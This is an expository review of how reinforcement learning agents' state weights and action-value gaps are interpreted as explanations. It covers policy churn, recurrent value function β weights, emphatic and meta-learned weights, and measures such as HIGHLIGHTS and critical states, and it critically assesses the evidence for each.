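Small value changes flip greedy choices far more often than most researchers expected. Schaul and colleagues studied Atari-playing agents that learn action values with a neural network. After a single training update, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states for the agent DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. At the observed rate, an agent would change its preferred action in each state about a million times over ten million updates.

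Many of these flips do not visibly hurt performance. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, about 5% of greedy actions still flipped with each update. Schaul and colleagues explain that many different policies can earn the same return, for example when the agent is falling and its movement controls have no effect. Most flips were between actions that were not equivalent, however, so interchangeable controls are not the main cause.

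Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. They also found that larger action gaps went with less churn under the same algorithm, as one would expect from the two junctions. In their Atari ablations, replacing the deep network with a linear one reduced churn the most.

Schaul and colleagues had only a preliminary hint that churn was also high in actor-critic agents. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, later found churn in three such agents (PPO, TD3 and SAC). They define churn as a change in a network's output for states outside the batch it is training on. Value churn alters the signal that trains the actor, the altered actor changes the critic's targets, and the errors can build up.

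To break this cycle, they added a penalty on unwanted changes in either the actor or the critic. For TD3 and SAC, stabilising the actor often improved learning, while stabilising the critic helped only slightly. They suggest this is because the actor chooses the actions directly and these algorithms already train against a slowly updated copy of the critic. Much of the harmful instability seems to arise in the actor's own network, which makes it harder to trace a change in the policy back to the value of a particular state.

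Churn also complicates the value-change test. A network can't easily change its value for one state alone, because the same parameters produce its values for other states. The policy would also have changed somewhere without the edit. If an experimenter edits a value, trains for one update and finds that 10% of greedy actions have flipped, that could be ordinary churn. To show that the edit had an effect, the experimenter needs many pairs of training runs with and without it, and the runs in these pairs have to differ more than two unedited runs do.

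### Where the weight and the policy come apart

Thodoroff and colleagues set the best weights for the Y-chain by hand, with a β of 1 at the fork, where the agent has nothing to decide. This is a slightly weak counterexample to the idea that a high β marks a decision, because the rewards cancel out. The true value is therefore 0 both at the fork and just before it, and any β would give the same estimate there.

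The states just after the fork are a clearer example. If V holds the true values, the estimate has to move from 0 to a clearly positive or negative number as soon as the agent enters a branch, which requires a β of 1. The agent has nothing to decide in those states either, and β is high because entering the branch has just changed the expected return.

The opposite failure occurs when the values do not reflect how crucial a decision is. Suppose an agent always takes the better turn at both junctions, and its state value is 0.81 one step before each junction, 0.90 at the junction and 1.0 afterwards. These identical sequences give no basis for a weight learned only from them to differ between the junctions, although a mistake at junction 2 would reduce the return far more. If the agent sometimes explores, the value will drop sharply after a wrong turn at junction 2. But the drop happens in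 the bad state that follows, so β could be high there and still be ordinary at the junction itself.

If the current value at a state always equals the previous estimate, β gets no gradient there, so data from that state do not determine β. A low β in a stretch of constant values may therefore mean only that no gradient raised it.

V and β can also compensate for each other. Suppose the agent always reaches a state with a previous estimate of 0.2 and the target is 0.8. The critic can match the target with a β of 1 and a V of 0.8, a β of 0.75 and a V of 1.0, or a β of 0.5 and a V of 1.4. The loss is the same for all three unless the previous estimate varies between visits. Two critics could therefore make identical predictions while their β plots mark different states as "important".

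### What the weight does explain

β gives an exact account of how the critic puts its estimate together. If the current state has a β of 0.4 and someone raises its V by 0.3, the estimate rises by exactly 0.12. If an earlier state has a share of 0.09, the same edit there raises the estimate by 0.027. The question about giving a state a different value has a precise answer if "policy" is replaced by "value estimate". The answer doesn't extend to why V has the value it does, since V comes from a neural network that β does not describe.

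Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute over attention weights in the same year. An attention layer gives each word in a text a weight, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted combination. Many papers had used these weights to explain which words were responsible for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights used as explanations should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

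Neither condition held consistently in models that read the text with a recurrent network. Jain and Wallace measured the rank correlation between the attention weights and the sensitivity of the output to each word, where 1 means perfect agreement. The averages across their datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent models and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01.

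*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to medical records and added one that replaced the learned weights with word scores from a simple linear model.

The main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them afterwards breaks the link that might have made them explanatory. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights for one text at a time, which does not show that a trained model would ever produce them. They had also given no baseline for how much the weights normally vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention only had to provide one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one.

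Thodoroff and colleagues did not compare β with independent measures of importance, as the first test would require. In the second test, replacing every β in a finished agent with 0.5 would certainly leave a separate actor's behavior unchanged, because β is used only to compute the value estimate. Attention weights are at least used to compute the prediction from the text.

The objection to swapping weights after training is that β might matter while the actor is learning. A fair comparison would train agents with different weights from the start. Ordinary PPO already provides one such comparison, since it is the same method with β fixed at 1 everywhere. Without sensor noise, it earned only slightly less reward than the recurrent version, so an agent can evidently learn these tasks about as well without the pattern in β. That comparison doesn't show whether the two kinds of agent learned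 the same policy.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for a baseline applies equally to β. Without knowing how much β varies between training runs, we can't tell whether the hopper's cycle is typical.

### The hopper interpretation as a hypothesis

The best argument for the hopper interpretation is physical. While the robot is in the air, its centre of mass follows an arc that its joints cannot change. On the ground, its joints can push against the floor, and a small error may decide whether it makes the next jump or falls. Actions therefore have a large effect during ground contact, and the robot's prospects can change quickly. If the critic's current estimate is also most useful then, β will be high where decisions matter, even though the loss has no term for decisions.

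This is plausible, and it would make β a convenient indicator, since β requires no extra experiments once the agent has trained. But the value estimate could also jump because joint speeds change abruptly when the foot hits the ground, whether or not the next action matters. The flight phase isn't obviously trivial either, because the robot has to position its leg for the landing.

The hypothesis also needs rewording. If the actions in the air really are trivial, their values must be nearly equal, so a small change in values should alter the policy more easily in the air than on the ground. *Recurrent Value Functions* implies the opposite in its question. A more defensible version would be that β is high where a different action would reduce the robot's return more. An experimenter could test this by forcing the same small change in the action at various points in the cycle and checking whether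 the return falls more where β is high.

An even simpler check would keep the trained actor fixed and train several new critics for it, with different random seeds and network sizes. The policy would be identical each time, so any difference in β would come from the critics. If the cycle disappeared with a better critic, as the simple calculation suggests it might, β would be measuring how hard the hopper's values are to learn.

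## Other state weights used in training

Recurrent value functions are one of several methods that assign weights to states during training. The methods differ in who or what sets the weights and in what the weights are meant to improve. The more directly the policy influences a weight, the stronger the case for treating that weight as information about the policy.

| Weight | Attached to | Set by | Purpose |
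|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | A state | The user | Accurate values where the user wants them |
| Preference | A state | The user | Learning from states with reliable values |
| Blending coefficient | A state and the latest rewards | Training, from prediction errors | Accurate values |
| Learned interest | A state | Training, from the results of earlier updates | Faster learning |
| Pairwise weight | Two states and the time between them | Training, from the results of earlier updates | Judging actions by the rewards they affect |
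| Policy-shaped loss weight | Part of an image | The policy's sensitivity to that part | Better predictions of what the agent will see |

### Weights chosen by the user

A critic usually has far fewer parameters than the environment has states, so it cannot get every value right. *Selective Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Borsa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three states, each worth 1. The critic has two parameters, and its estimates are w₁ for the first state, w₂ for the second and w₁ + w₂ for the third. If all three states count equally, the best compromise is 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, so every estimate is off by 1/3. If the first state does not count, the critic can get the other two right with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

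Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, leave this choice to the user, who gives each state a nonnegative interest i(s). The critic then tries to minimise

Σₛ d(s) · i(s) · (v(s) − v̂(s))²

where d(s) is how often the agent visits the state, v(s) is the true value and v̂(s) is the estimate. They point out that in tasks with episodes, people often care mainly about the value of the first state. Interest records where the user wants accuracy. It could be the same for a robot that always turns left and one that always turns right.

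The method does not apply interest to the updates directly. A state's estimate relies on the estimate for the next state, so the critic has to update that one too. For an agent that learns about the policy it is following, the size of each update depends on a running total F and an emphasis M:

Fₜ = i(sₜ) + γFₜ₋₁

Mₜ = λi(sₜ) + (1 − λ)Fₜ

Suppose the first state has an interest of 1, all others have 0, and γ is 0.9. If λ is 0, so that training relies fully on the value estimate for the next state, the emphasis on the first three states is 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If λ is 1, the emphasis is 1, 0 and 0. The policy and the interest are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from λ, a training setting.

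Sutton and colleagues designed emphatic learning for the off-policy case, in which an agent learns the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. Ordinary updates can then make the value estimates grow without limit. In one of their examples, a single parameter θ gives two states the estimates θ and 2θ. The policy under evaluation always moves to the second state, while the policy that collects the data spends half its time in each. Emphatic learning stops θ from growing by giving the second state 19 times the weight of the first (9.5 against 0.5). Every reward in this example is zero, so no action affects the return, and the large weight serves only to keep the learning stable.

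Chelu and colleagues show that carelessly chosen weights can cause the same runaway growth even when the agent learns about its own policy. They also show that unequal weights can help. When they added noise to about half of the observations in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that weighted all its experience equally did far worse than before. Giving the noisy observations less weight restored its original performance, averaged over five runs. The low weights mark noisy images, in which a ghost can be just as close to Ms. Pac-Man as in clear ones.

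Emphasis depends on the path the agent took to a state, which makes the updates noisy. The agent in *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2022) learns its emphatic weights instead, and it outperformed baseline agents on Atari games. A learned emphatic weight estimates how much other value estimates rely on a state, but on a plot it could easily be mistaken for a map of important decisions.

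Anand, who had worked on recurrent value functions, later helped design another weight with the symbol β. Anand and Precup (2021), in *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning*, give each state a preference between 0 and 1. A state with a preference of 1 gets a full update, and earlier states learn from its value. A state with a preference of 0 gets no update, and earlier states skip it and learn from a later one. The target is

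Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ[β(sₜ₊₁)V(sₜ₊₁) + (1 − β(sₜ₊₁))Gₜ₊₁]

This formula replaces an unreliable estimate with one from the future, whereas a recurrent value function uses one from the past. In the example that motivates the method, an agent makes a choice in a state it can recognise, walks through a corridor of identical-looking states, and then reaches the outcome. If the corridor states have a preference of 0, the outcome's value passes directly back to the choice. High preferences then coincide with the decision only because someone who knew the layout assigned them that way.

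The algorithm takes the preference function as an input and does not learn it. In their first experiment, a random walk over 19 states, Anand and Precup gave every state the same preference. They mention that a state might be preferred because it occurs often in successful runs or because its value estimate is more reliable than those of other states, but a reader cannot tell from the preference value alone which reason applied.

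### A weight trained on prediction errors

Two years before *Recurrent Value Functions*, Xu, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Value Approximators*, had already trained a critic to decide when to trust its past estimates. Their blending coefficient, also written β, runs in the opposite direction to the emphasis function, so a high β means that the critic trusts the past. The blended estimate is

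Gᵝₜ = (1 − βₜ)Vₜ + βₜ(Gᵝₜ₋₁ − Rₜ)/γ

The last term takes the previous estimate, subtracts the reward just received and divides by the discount factor. This avoids the copying error in the Y-chain. An estimate of 0.81 one step before an aliased state becomes 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, the aliased state's true value.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with a walker who crosses a foggy valley and tries to predict how many steps remain to the next hilltop. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. If the walker can see from the first hill that 40 steps remain, the value there is −40. Every place looks the same in the fog, so the best estimate from the current view alone is an average. If β is 1, the walker ignores the view and counts down from 40, which gives exactly −37 after three steps.

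Thodoroff and colleagues train V and β on one shared loss, which allows errors in one to compensate for errors in the other. Xu and colleagues use one loss to move V towards the target and another to adjust only β. If the target is 0.8, the projection from the past is 1.0 and β is 0.5, a shared loss can bring the blend to the target by lowering V to 0.6, which is wrong. With separate losses, V moves to 0.8 and β then falls towards 0, because the projection only makes the blend worse. When Xu and colleagues tried a shared loss, it performed substantially worse, and they suspect this kind of compensation was one reason.

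Separate losses make it clearer that the coefficient β represents how far the critic should rely on the projected estimate instead of the direct one. β can still preserve an early mistake, because the first loss has a weight of 1 − β. A poor V raises β, and a high β then slows the learning that would improve V. Xu and colleagues limited this effect by keeping β below 1.

They tested the method on 57 Atari games, with one training run per game. In games started from positions human players had reached, the median score rose from 68.5% to 93.5% of human performance. In the games they plotted in detail, β grew larger where the direct estimates were much less accurate than the blended ones. This is good evidence that a weight of this type tracks the critic's weaknesses, and it supports the suspicion that the emphasis function does too.

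Xu and colleagues do not present the coefficient as an explanation of the policy. They say performance did not improve in many games because better value estimates affect the critic directly but the actor only indirectly. The actor and critic share most of one neural network, so training the critic also changes features that the actor uses. But the agent does not use the coefficient itself to choose actions, and the coefficient depends on the last 50 rewards as well as on the state.

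### Weights trained on the policy's progress

A different approach trains the weights on whether they help the policy to improve. The agent updates its policy with the current weights, collects new experience, and then adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the updated policy better. If η stands for the parameters of the weights and θ′ for the updated policy parameters, the adjustment follows the meta-gradient

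∇J(θ′) · ∂θ′/∂η

The first factor measures how the return J responds to the policy, and the second measures how the policy responds to the weights. The second factor resembles Thodoroff and colleagues' question about altering the policy, but it concerns a change to the weight on an update rather than to a state's value. It also covers only one or a few updates, so it describes only a brief part of training.

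In *Adaptive Interest for Emphatic Reinforcement Learning*, Klissarov, Fakoor and colleagues (2022) use meta-gradients to learn the interest function. Their motivating example is a chain of four states with a reward of 1 at the right end and 100 at the more distant left end. The policy that collects the data tends to go right, which misleads an ordinary agent. They first set the interest by hand to 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 from left to right. This helped, but 500 updates were not enough to reach a good policy. An interest that changed during training worked much faster. It was high only in the leftmost state at first, then rose in the next state, and so on until information about the large reward reached the start.

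A snapshot of that interest early in training would highlight the leftmost state, and a later one would highlight other states too. Both snapshots would come from a run that ends in the policy of going left.

Klissarov and colleagues report that the interest their method learns seems to highlight important states such as bottlenecks, which many routes pass through, and that it helps when the agent moves to a new task. This interpretation concerns the layout of the environment. The corridor before the delivery robot's junction is also a bottleneck, although it involves no decision.

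Some of their results also suggest a simpler account. They tested two versions of the Four Rooms maze in which the agent only had to estimate values for fixed policies. In the harder version, learned interest almost halved the error of non-emphatic methods, and setting the interest to the size of the latest prediction error did nearly as well. They add that heuristics like this one did not generally help across their experiments, so learned interest probably isn't just a copy of the prediction error. But learned interest was useful in the maze experiments even though the policies never changed.

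Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, use the same training principle for a richer kind of weight. Suppose someone takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning, has a day of good and bad moments at work, and stays dry on the way home. An ordinary return credits the umbrella with the whole day. Zheng and colleagues replace it with

Gₜ = Σₖ f(sₜ, sₖ, k − t) · Rₖ

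where f is a number between 0 and 1. It sets how much the reward at a later state sₖ counts when the agent judges its action at sₜ. With a weight of 1 on the journey home and 0 on the working day, the umbrella gets credit only for what it affected.

The right pairwise weights remove the noise that unrelated rewards add to a comparison of two actions, without biasing the comparison. If 20 unrelated rewards each have a variance of 25, they add 500 to the variance of the return. That is a standard deviation of about 22, enough to hide a difference of 10 between the actions for a long time.

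Zheng and colleagues checked the learned weights in two tasks where they knew which rewards depended on which choices. The first is a branching network of 45 states. The agent makes choices in 15 of them and receives no reward there. These choices determine which rewards of +1 or −1 it receives in the other 30, where it has no choice. The handcrafted weights are 1 where a reward depends on a choice and 0 where it does not. The learned weights started near 0.5, then rose where the handcrafted weight was 1 and fell where it was 0.

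The match holds only for weights on rewards. Zheng and colleagues also trained weights on temporal-difference errors, the gaps between successive value estimates. These weights were high in the first part of the network, where there are no rewards, because the errors there become informative once the critic has learned something. They describe the plotted weights as one snapshot and found that the weights changed sensibly with the critic's accuracy. Two sets of weights trained to speed up the same learner on the same task can therefore highlight different states.

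New policies also trained slightly faster with the learned reward weights than with the handcrafted ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the learned weights had adapted to how the policy learns, which the handcrafted weights could not do. If so, the learned weights worked better because they departed from an exact description of the task. Every method eventually reached the best possible policy, including ordinary returns without such weights.

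The second task has three phases. The agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, 90 steps to collect apples with noisy rewards, and 15 steps to open a door, which requires the key and gives a reward of 10. The key has no effect on the apples. The handcrafted weights therefore link actions in the key phase to rewards in the door phase, and they are 0 between the apple phase and the other two. Within a phase, the weights shrink by about 8% per step, so a reward 20 steps away counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

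The learned weights looked largely the same as the handcrafted ones on a heat map. They connected the key to the door across the 90 steps between them, and they fell off quickly with time among the apples. This is impressive, since the agent wasn't told about either pattern. But the comparison is visual, and only the connection between key and door is a fact about the task. The quick fall-off is a choice that makes apple collecting easier to learn, so the handcrafted weights are partly a training aid. They also led to faster learning than the learned weights in this task, the reverse of the result in the branching network.

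One of the methods that did worse learns a single weight for each time step instead of one for each pair. It was third best at learning to open the door but did poorly overall. Zheng and colleagues think a single set of weights forces a compromise between distant and immediate rewards. The door reward matters a great deal for judging the agent's moves near the key but not at all for judging its moves among the apples. A single weight, including a state weight such as β, cannot represent both.

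The evidence supports Zheng and colleagues' view that the learned weights sensibly reflect the task's structure, but weights can do that without describing the finished policy. The door depends on the key whether or not the agent has learned to pick it up, so a high weight between the two phases is equally correct for an agent that always walks past the key. The training signal also fades as the policy stops improving, because the meta-gradient rewards only further improvement. Weights that were useful early can then remain without affecting what the agent does.

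### A weight taken from the policy itself

In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) use the policy to weight prediction errors when training a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's actions will change what it observes. A world model has limited capacity and can use it on irrelevant background. They therefore make errors count more in the parts of the image to which the policy is most sensitive.

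One method adds the components of the agent's action into one number and calculates how much that number would change if each pixel changed slightly. These gradients are noisy, so a separate network divides the image into objects, and each pixel gets the average absolute gradient of its object. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 over the image and mixes them with a uniform weight in a ratio of nine to one.

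This puts a small observation change into every training step. The weight measures what the policy responds to more directly than any other in the table, but the calculation discards some information. Because the weights average 1 in every image, they can show that a leg matters more than the floor but not that one moment matters more than another. Adding up the action components can also hide a response. If changing a pixel would raise one joint's action by 0.3 and lower another's by 0.3, that pixel gets a gradient of zero, although the movement would change.

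Hutson and colleagues tested the method with backgrounds made of coloured squares. The backgrounds were complicated, but they depended only on the time and the agent's previous action, so they were perfectly predictable and useless for the task. DreamerV3, the unmodified version of their agent, learned to reproduce the background but not the running "cheetah" in front of it. It scored 158, compared with 383 with policy-shaped prediction and 565 for DrQv2, an agent without a world model. Each score is an average of only three runs.

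The higher score is not clear evidence that the weights found the right objects. The full method also discourages the image encoder from storing the agent's previous action. With that component but no gradient weights, the score was 324, about three quarters of the way from 158 to 383. Weights from the critic's gradient, without the other components, scored 446, though these runs varied a great deal. Hutson and colleagues had expected the policy's gradient to be more informative than the critic's.

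When the background never changed, using raw policy gradients as weights lowered the score from 521 (without weights) to 418. Hutson and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of gradients as explanations. A policy trained on only one background has no reason to learn to ignore changes in it, so its gradient there may be large. The weight would then accurately reflect how the policy would respond to a different background, but the agent never encounters one. The second component and averaging over objects together raised the score to 712.

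Hutson and colleagues also use the weights to show what is important to the agent. As they expected, the maps highlight the cheetah, and sometimes only its rear leg when that is the only leg near the ground. That would fit the idea that ground contact matters for control, but at other times the maps highlight the whole body. The researchers selected these images as examples and did not test whether removing or altering the leg changed the agent's movements.

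The weights also influence the policy they measure. If the policy ignores an object early in training, the world model is trained only weakly to represent it, and the policy is then less likely to learn to use it. Hutson and colleagues added the uniform tenth of the weight to prevent this. A low weight on an object in a finished agent could therefore mean that the object is irrelevant to the task, or that the agent overlooked it early and never represented it well enough to learn whether it was useful.

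## Importance as the gap between action values

A state weight can also come from comparing the agent's options. If one action in a state leads to a much higher return than another, the choice there matters. The usual measure of importance is the range of the action values, from best to worst:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. At the delivery robot's junction the range is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. In the corridor, where the robot can only drive forward, it is 0, even though the state value is high. It also ranks the two junctions of the earlier example by the cost of a wrong turn, which a value change did not.

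The range is a prediction of how much worse the agent would do if it were forced to take the worst action instead of the best. The prediction comes from the agent's own action values, without testing it. It depends on the policy because the agent returns to following the policy after the mistake. A driver who knows the area loses a few minutes by missing a motorway exit, while one who doesn't may lose an hour, so the exit has a larger range for the second driver.

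### Clips that summarise an agent

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the range to choose short clips that show people how an agent behaves. Someone deciding whether to trust a self-driving car can't watch all of its driving, and much of the footage may show only a traffic jam. The measure comes from research on teacher agents, which have to decide when advice would help a student agent most.

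The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the trained agent through 50 games and calculates the range of action values at every step. It keeps five states and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a state with a larger range. It shows each of the five in a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers see how the situation arose. The largest ranges often come from nearly identical scenes, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. A less important scene can then stay in the summary if it looks different from the others.

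To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty online participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they wanted to play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Every participant saw summaries made from HIGHLIGHTS clips, from random clips and from the first clips of a run.

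The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The comparison with random clips is more informative because the first clips were misleading, and several participants thought the best agent looked reckless early in the game. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips only when participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment with 48 participants, the odds were 3.1 times as high as with random clips, and the advantage held for all three pairs of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

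This is decent evidence that the range picks out moments that reveal an agent's skill. Amir and Amir leave to future work whether the clips help people predict an agent's next move. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise how much it leaves out.

The clips also tend to make the agent look better than it is. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes them as representative of the agent's best performance and argues that users need to see its limitations too. The formula partly explains this bias, because a large range requires at least one good option. If ghosts have cornered Ms. Pac-Man and every move is fatal, the range is close to 0. HIGHLIGHTS is still in use, for example as the baseline in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025), which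 tests written summaries of policies.

### Critical states and trust

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide when to take over from a robot. They define a critical state in two ways. In the first, the best action value must exceed the average action value by more than a threshold. This difference is the loss the agent can expect if it picks an action at random. In the second, the entropy of the policy,

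H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

must be below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For the robot that turns left four times in five it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0 for a robot that always turns left.

Entropy is attractive as an explanation because it can be computed from the policy alone, without a critic. But many trained agents settle on one action almost everywhere, even where the choice makes no difference, so almost every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. This encourages the agent to act randomly wherever doing so loses less reward than the bonus adds.

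Even so, they found the version based on action values more reliable, because a policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. Suppose a simulator treats every steering command beyond a limit as the limit itself. A policy can spread its probabilities over those commands and have high entropy even though it steers the car the same way every time. Other researchers still use the entropy version. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a learned reward function by contrasting a trajectory with an alternative that branches off from it. One of their six criteria for a good explanation favours branching in a state where the policy's entropy is low.

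Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors in a set of critical states. They assigned 72 participants to six groups and showed five of the groups handmade sets of critical states from the game Pong. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants trusted the policy much less if it took a wrong action in a critical state. Their trust did not fall significantly if the set left out a critical state or included an unimportant one.

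A second study used two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Each of the sixty participants saw either ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute drive from each policy. Only the group that saw critical states chose to take over significantly more often from the second policy than from the first. This group also reported more trust in the first policy, but the difference was not significant.

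Participants who saw critical states were also less likely than the other two groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, but the gain is doubtful for the worse policy, which could not handle two of the test situations.

### Variance across actions

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from uncertainty about the return. They call a state critical if knowing the agent's action removes much of that uncertainty. Their measure of state importance is

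SI(s) = Var(G | s) − Eₐ[Var(G | s, a)] = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

The first term is the variance of the return G before the action is known, and the second is the average variance that remains once it is known. Their difference equals the variance of the action values. Karino and colleagues give every action equal probability in this calculation, however rarely the policy takes it. At the delivery robot's junction, the action values 9 and 7.2 each lie 0.9 from their average, so the importance is 0.81.

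The range, the variance and the best-minus-average difference always rank states in the same order when there are only two actions, but can rank them differently when there are more. The table compares three states with four actions each, where a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0. It also includes the action gap (best minus second-best) and the entropy of a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1. Low entropy marks a critical state.

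| Measure | One bad action | Two bad actions | Three bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best minus average | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Best minus second-best | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Variance | 18.75 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The range and the variance both give the same score to a state where almost any action works and a state where only one does. The variance also scores the state with two bad actions above both. The best action value minus the average seems the most sensible default, because it rises with the number of bad actions and is easy to interpret.

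Karino and colleagues tested their measure in a 121-square maze split in two by a column of cliffs, with one safe square in the middle of the column. The variance was highest in that square, as it should be. They then used the measure in training. In the 10% of states with the highest variance, the agent took its estimated best action 95% of the time, and it explored more elsewhere to compensate. Over 100 runs of each method, this reduced the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path from 22,815 to 6,450. The same approach led to higher returns for most of training in the Atari game Breakout and in Walker2d, the simulated two-legged walker, with 25 runs per method.

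These results are better evidence for the measure than any picture of critical states. Karino and colleagues matched overall exploration in the comparison agents as closely as they could, so the improvement probably came from where the agent avoided random actions. This suggests that a random action does more harm in states with a high variance.

They also examined when the Walker2d agents discovered their most critical states. They saved the action-value network throughout training, along with every state the agent visited. At intervals of 10,000 steps, over two million steps in total, they used the network from that point to calculate the importance of all these states and select the top ten. They then found the smallest distance dₜ between any of these ten and any of the final ten, and converted it into a match ratio,

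mₜ = 1 − dₜ / d_max

where d_max is the largest such distance during training. In the two runs they plot, the return rose rapidly shortly after the ratio did, which they compare to getting the knack of the task. They saw this in "some but not all agents" and do not give a number.

The finding is suggestive but weak. The match ratio reaches 1 if a single state from the current ten matches one of the final ten, even if the other nine are very different from all of them. A general improvement in the network could also raise both the ratio and the return. A stronger test would give a new agent the final ten states at the start of training and check whether its return rises sooner.

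### Ranking whole trajectories

F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use the range to rank whole trajectories. They multiply it by a second term at each step and average the result over the trajectory. The term that worked best, V-Goal, should reflect how close the agent is to its goal. They define this proximity as |V(s)/V(s_final)|, the size of the state's value relative to that of the final state.

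F and colleagues tested several versions with PPO agents in two environments. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing up to a target height in as few steps as possible. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land safely within 1,000 steps. They collected good and bad trajectories from throughout training and compared the five that each version ranked highest.

| Range multiplied by | Acrobot, average steps | LunarLander, average reward | LunarLander, average steps |
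|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Decisiveness of the policy (from its entropy) | 73.2 | 121.27 | 871 |
| Advantage of the chosen action over the average | 70.0 | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| V-Goal | 68.8 | 207.13 | 319.2 |

The difference is barely more than one step in Acrobot but large in LunarLander. The LunarLander difference is large because selecting by the range alone gave trajectories that ran out of time.

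F and colleagues then returned to each state along the top trajectory, forced a different action and let the policy continue from there. In Acrobot, every alternative to the trajectory chosen with V-Goal was longer, while some alternatives to the one chosen by range alone were shorter. The rewards in LunarLander followed the same pattern. They conclude that V-Goal is better at identifying and explaining optimal behaviour.

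The evidence supports "identifying" more than "explaining". State values are high when the agent is about to succeed, so multiplying by them favours successful trajectories. F and colleagues could have found the best trajectory by sorting by recorded reward. Their procedure already uses the outcome to choose one of the top-ranked trajectories, so it is unsurprising that most detours from that one do worse.

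Every step in Acrobot gives a reward of −1, so values are more negative further from the goal. The ratio as printed would therefore be largest at the start of a trajectory rather than near the goal. The method also takes its action values from the PPO agent's critic, but a PPO critic normally estimates only state values, so the ranges depend on how well these are converted to action values. F and colleagues note that the ranking is of little use for a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are all about equally good.

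### Where the measure goes wrong

Even with perfect action values, the range cannot show why the agent chose an action. At the junction with the stairwell the range is enormous, but that robot turns left whatever it sees. Saulières describes work that adds saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips to supply some of the missing information. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead adds a breakdown of the expected reward by type, which can show viewers what the agent stands to gain from an action but not which features of the scene led to the choice.

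The worst action can also be one that no sensible policy would take. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the range to a small version of Pac-Man in which one policy had to eat all the ordinary food and lost reward for eating a power pill. The states with the largest ranges were those next to the pill, because stepping onto it would lose so much reward. Luss and colleagues object that such states are poor guides to where the policy is heading. They prefer "strategic states", which lie on many of the policy's likely routes out of a region, like the doors between rooms. In their user study, people guessed a policy's aim more accurately from strategic states than from decision-tree rules, but the study did not test HIGHLIGHTS clips. Their objection is fair if the goal is to show what the policy aims for. A supervisor who wants to know where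 a mistake would lose a lot of reward might still want to see the states next to the pill.

Importance can instead be measured by the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, as *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) does for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline. This gap is unaffected by absurd options, but it is 0 whenever two actions tie for best, even if all the others are fatal. It is also of little use for robots with continuous controls, since a steering angle almost identical to the best one is nearly always available.

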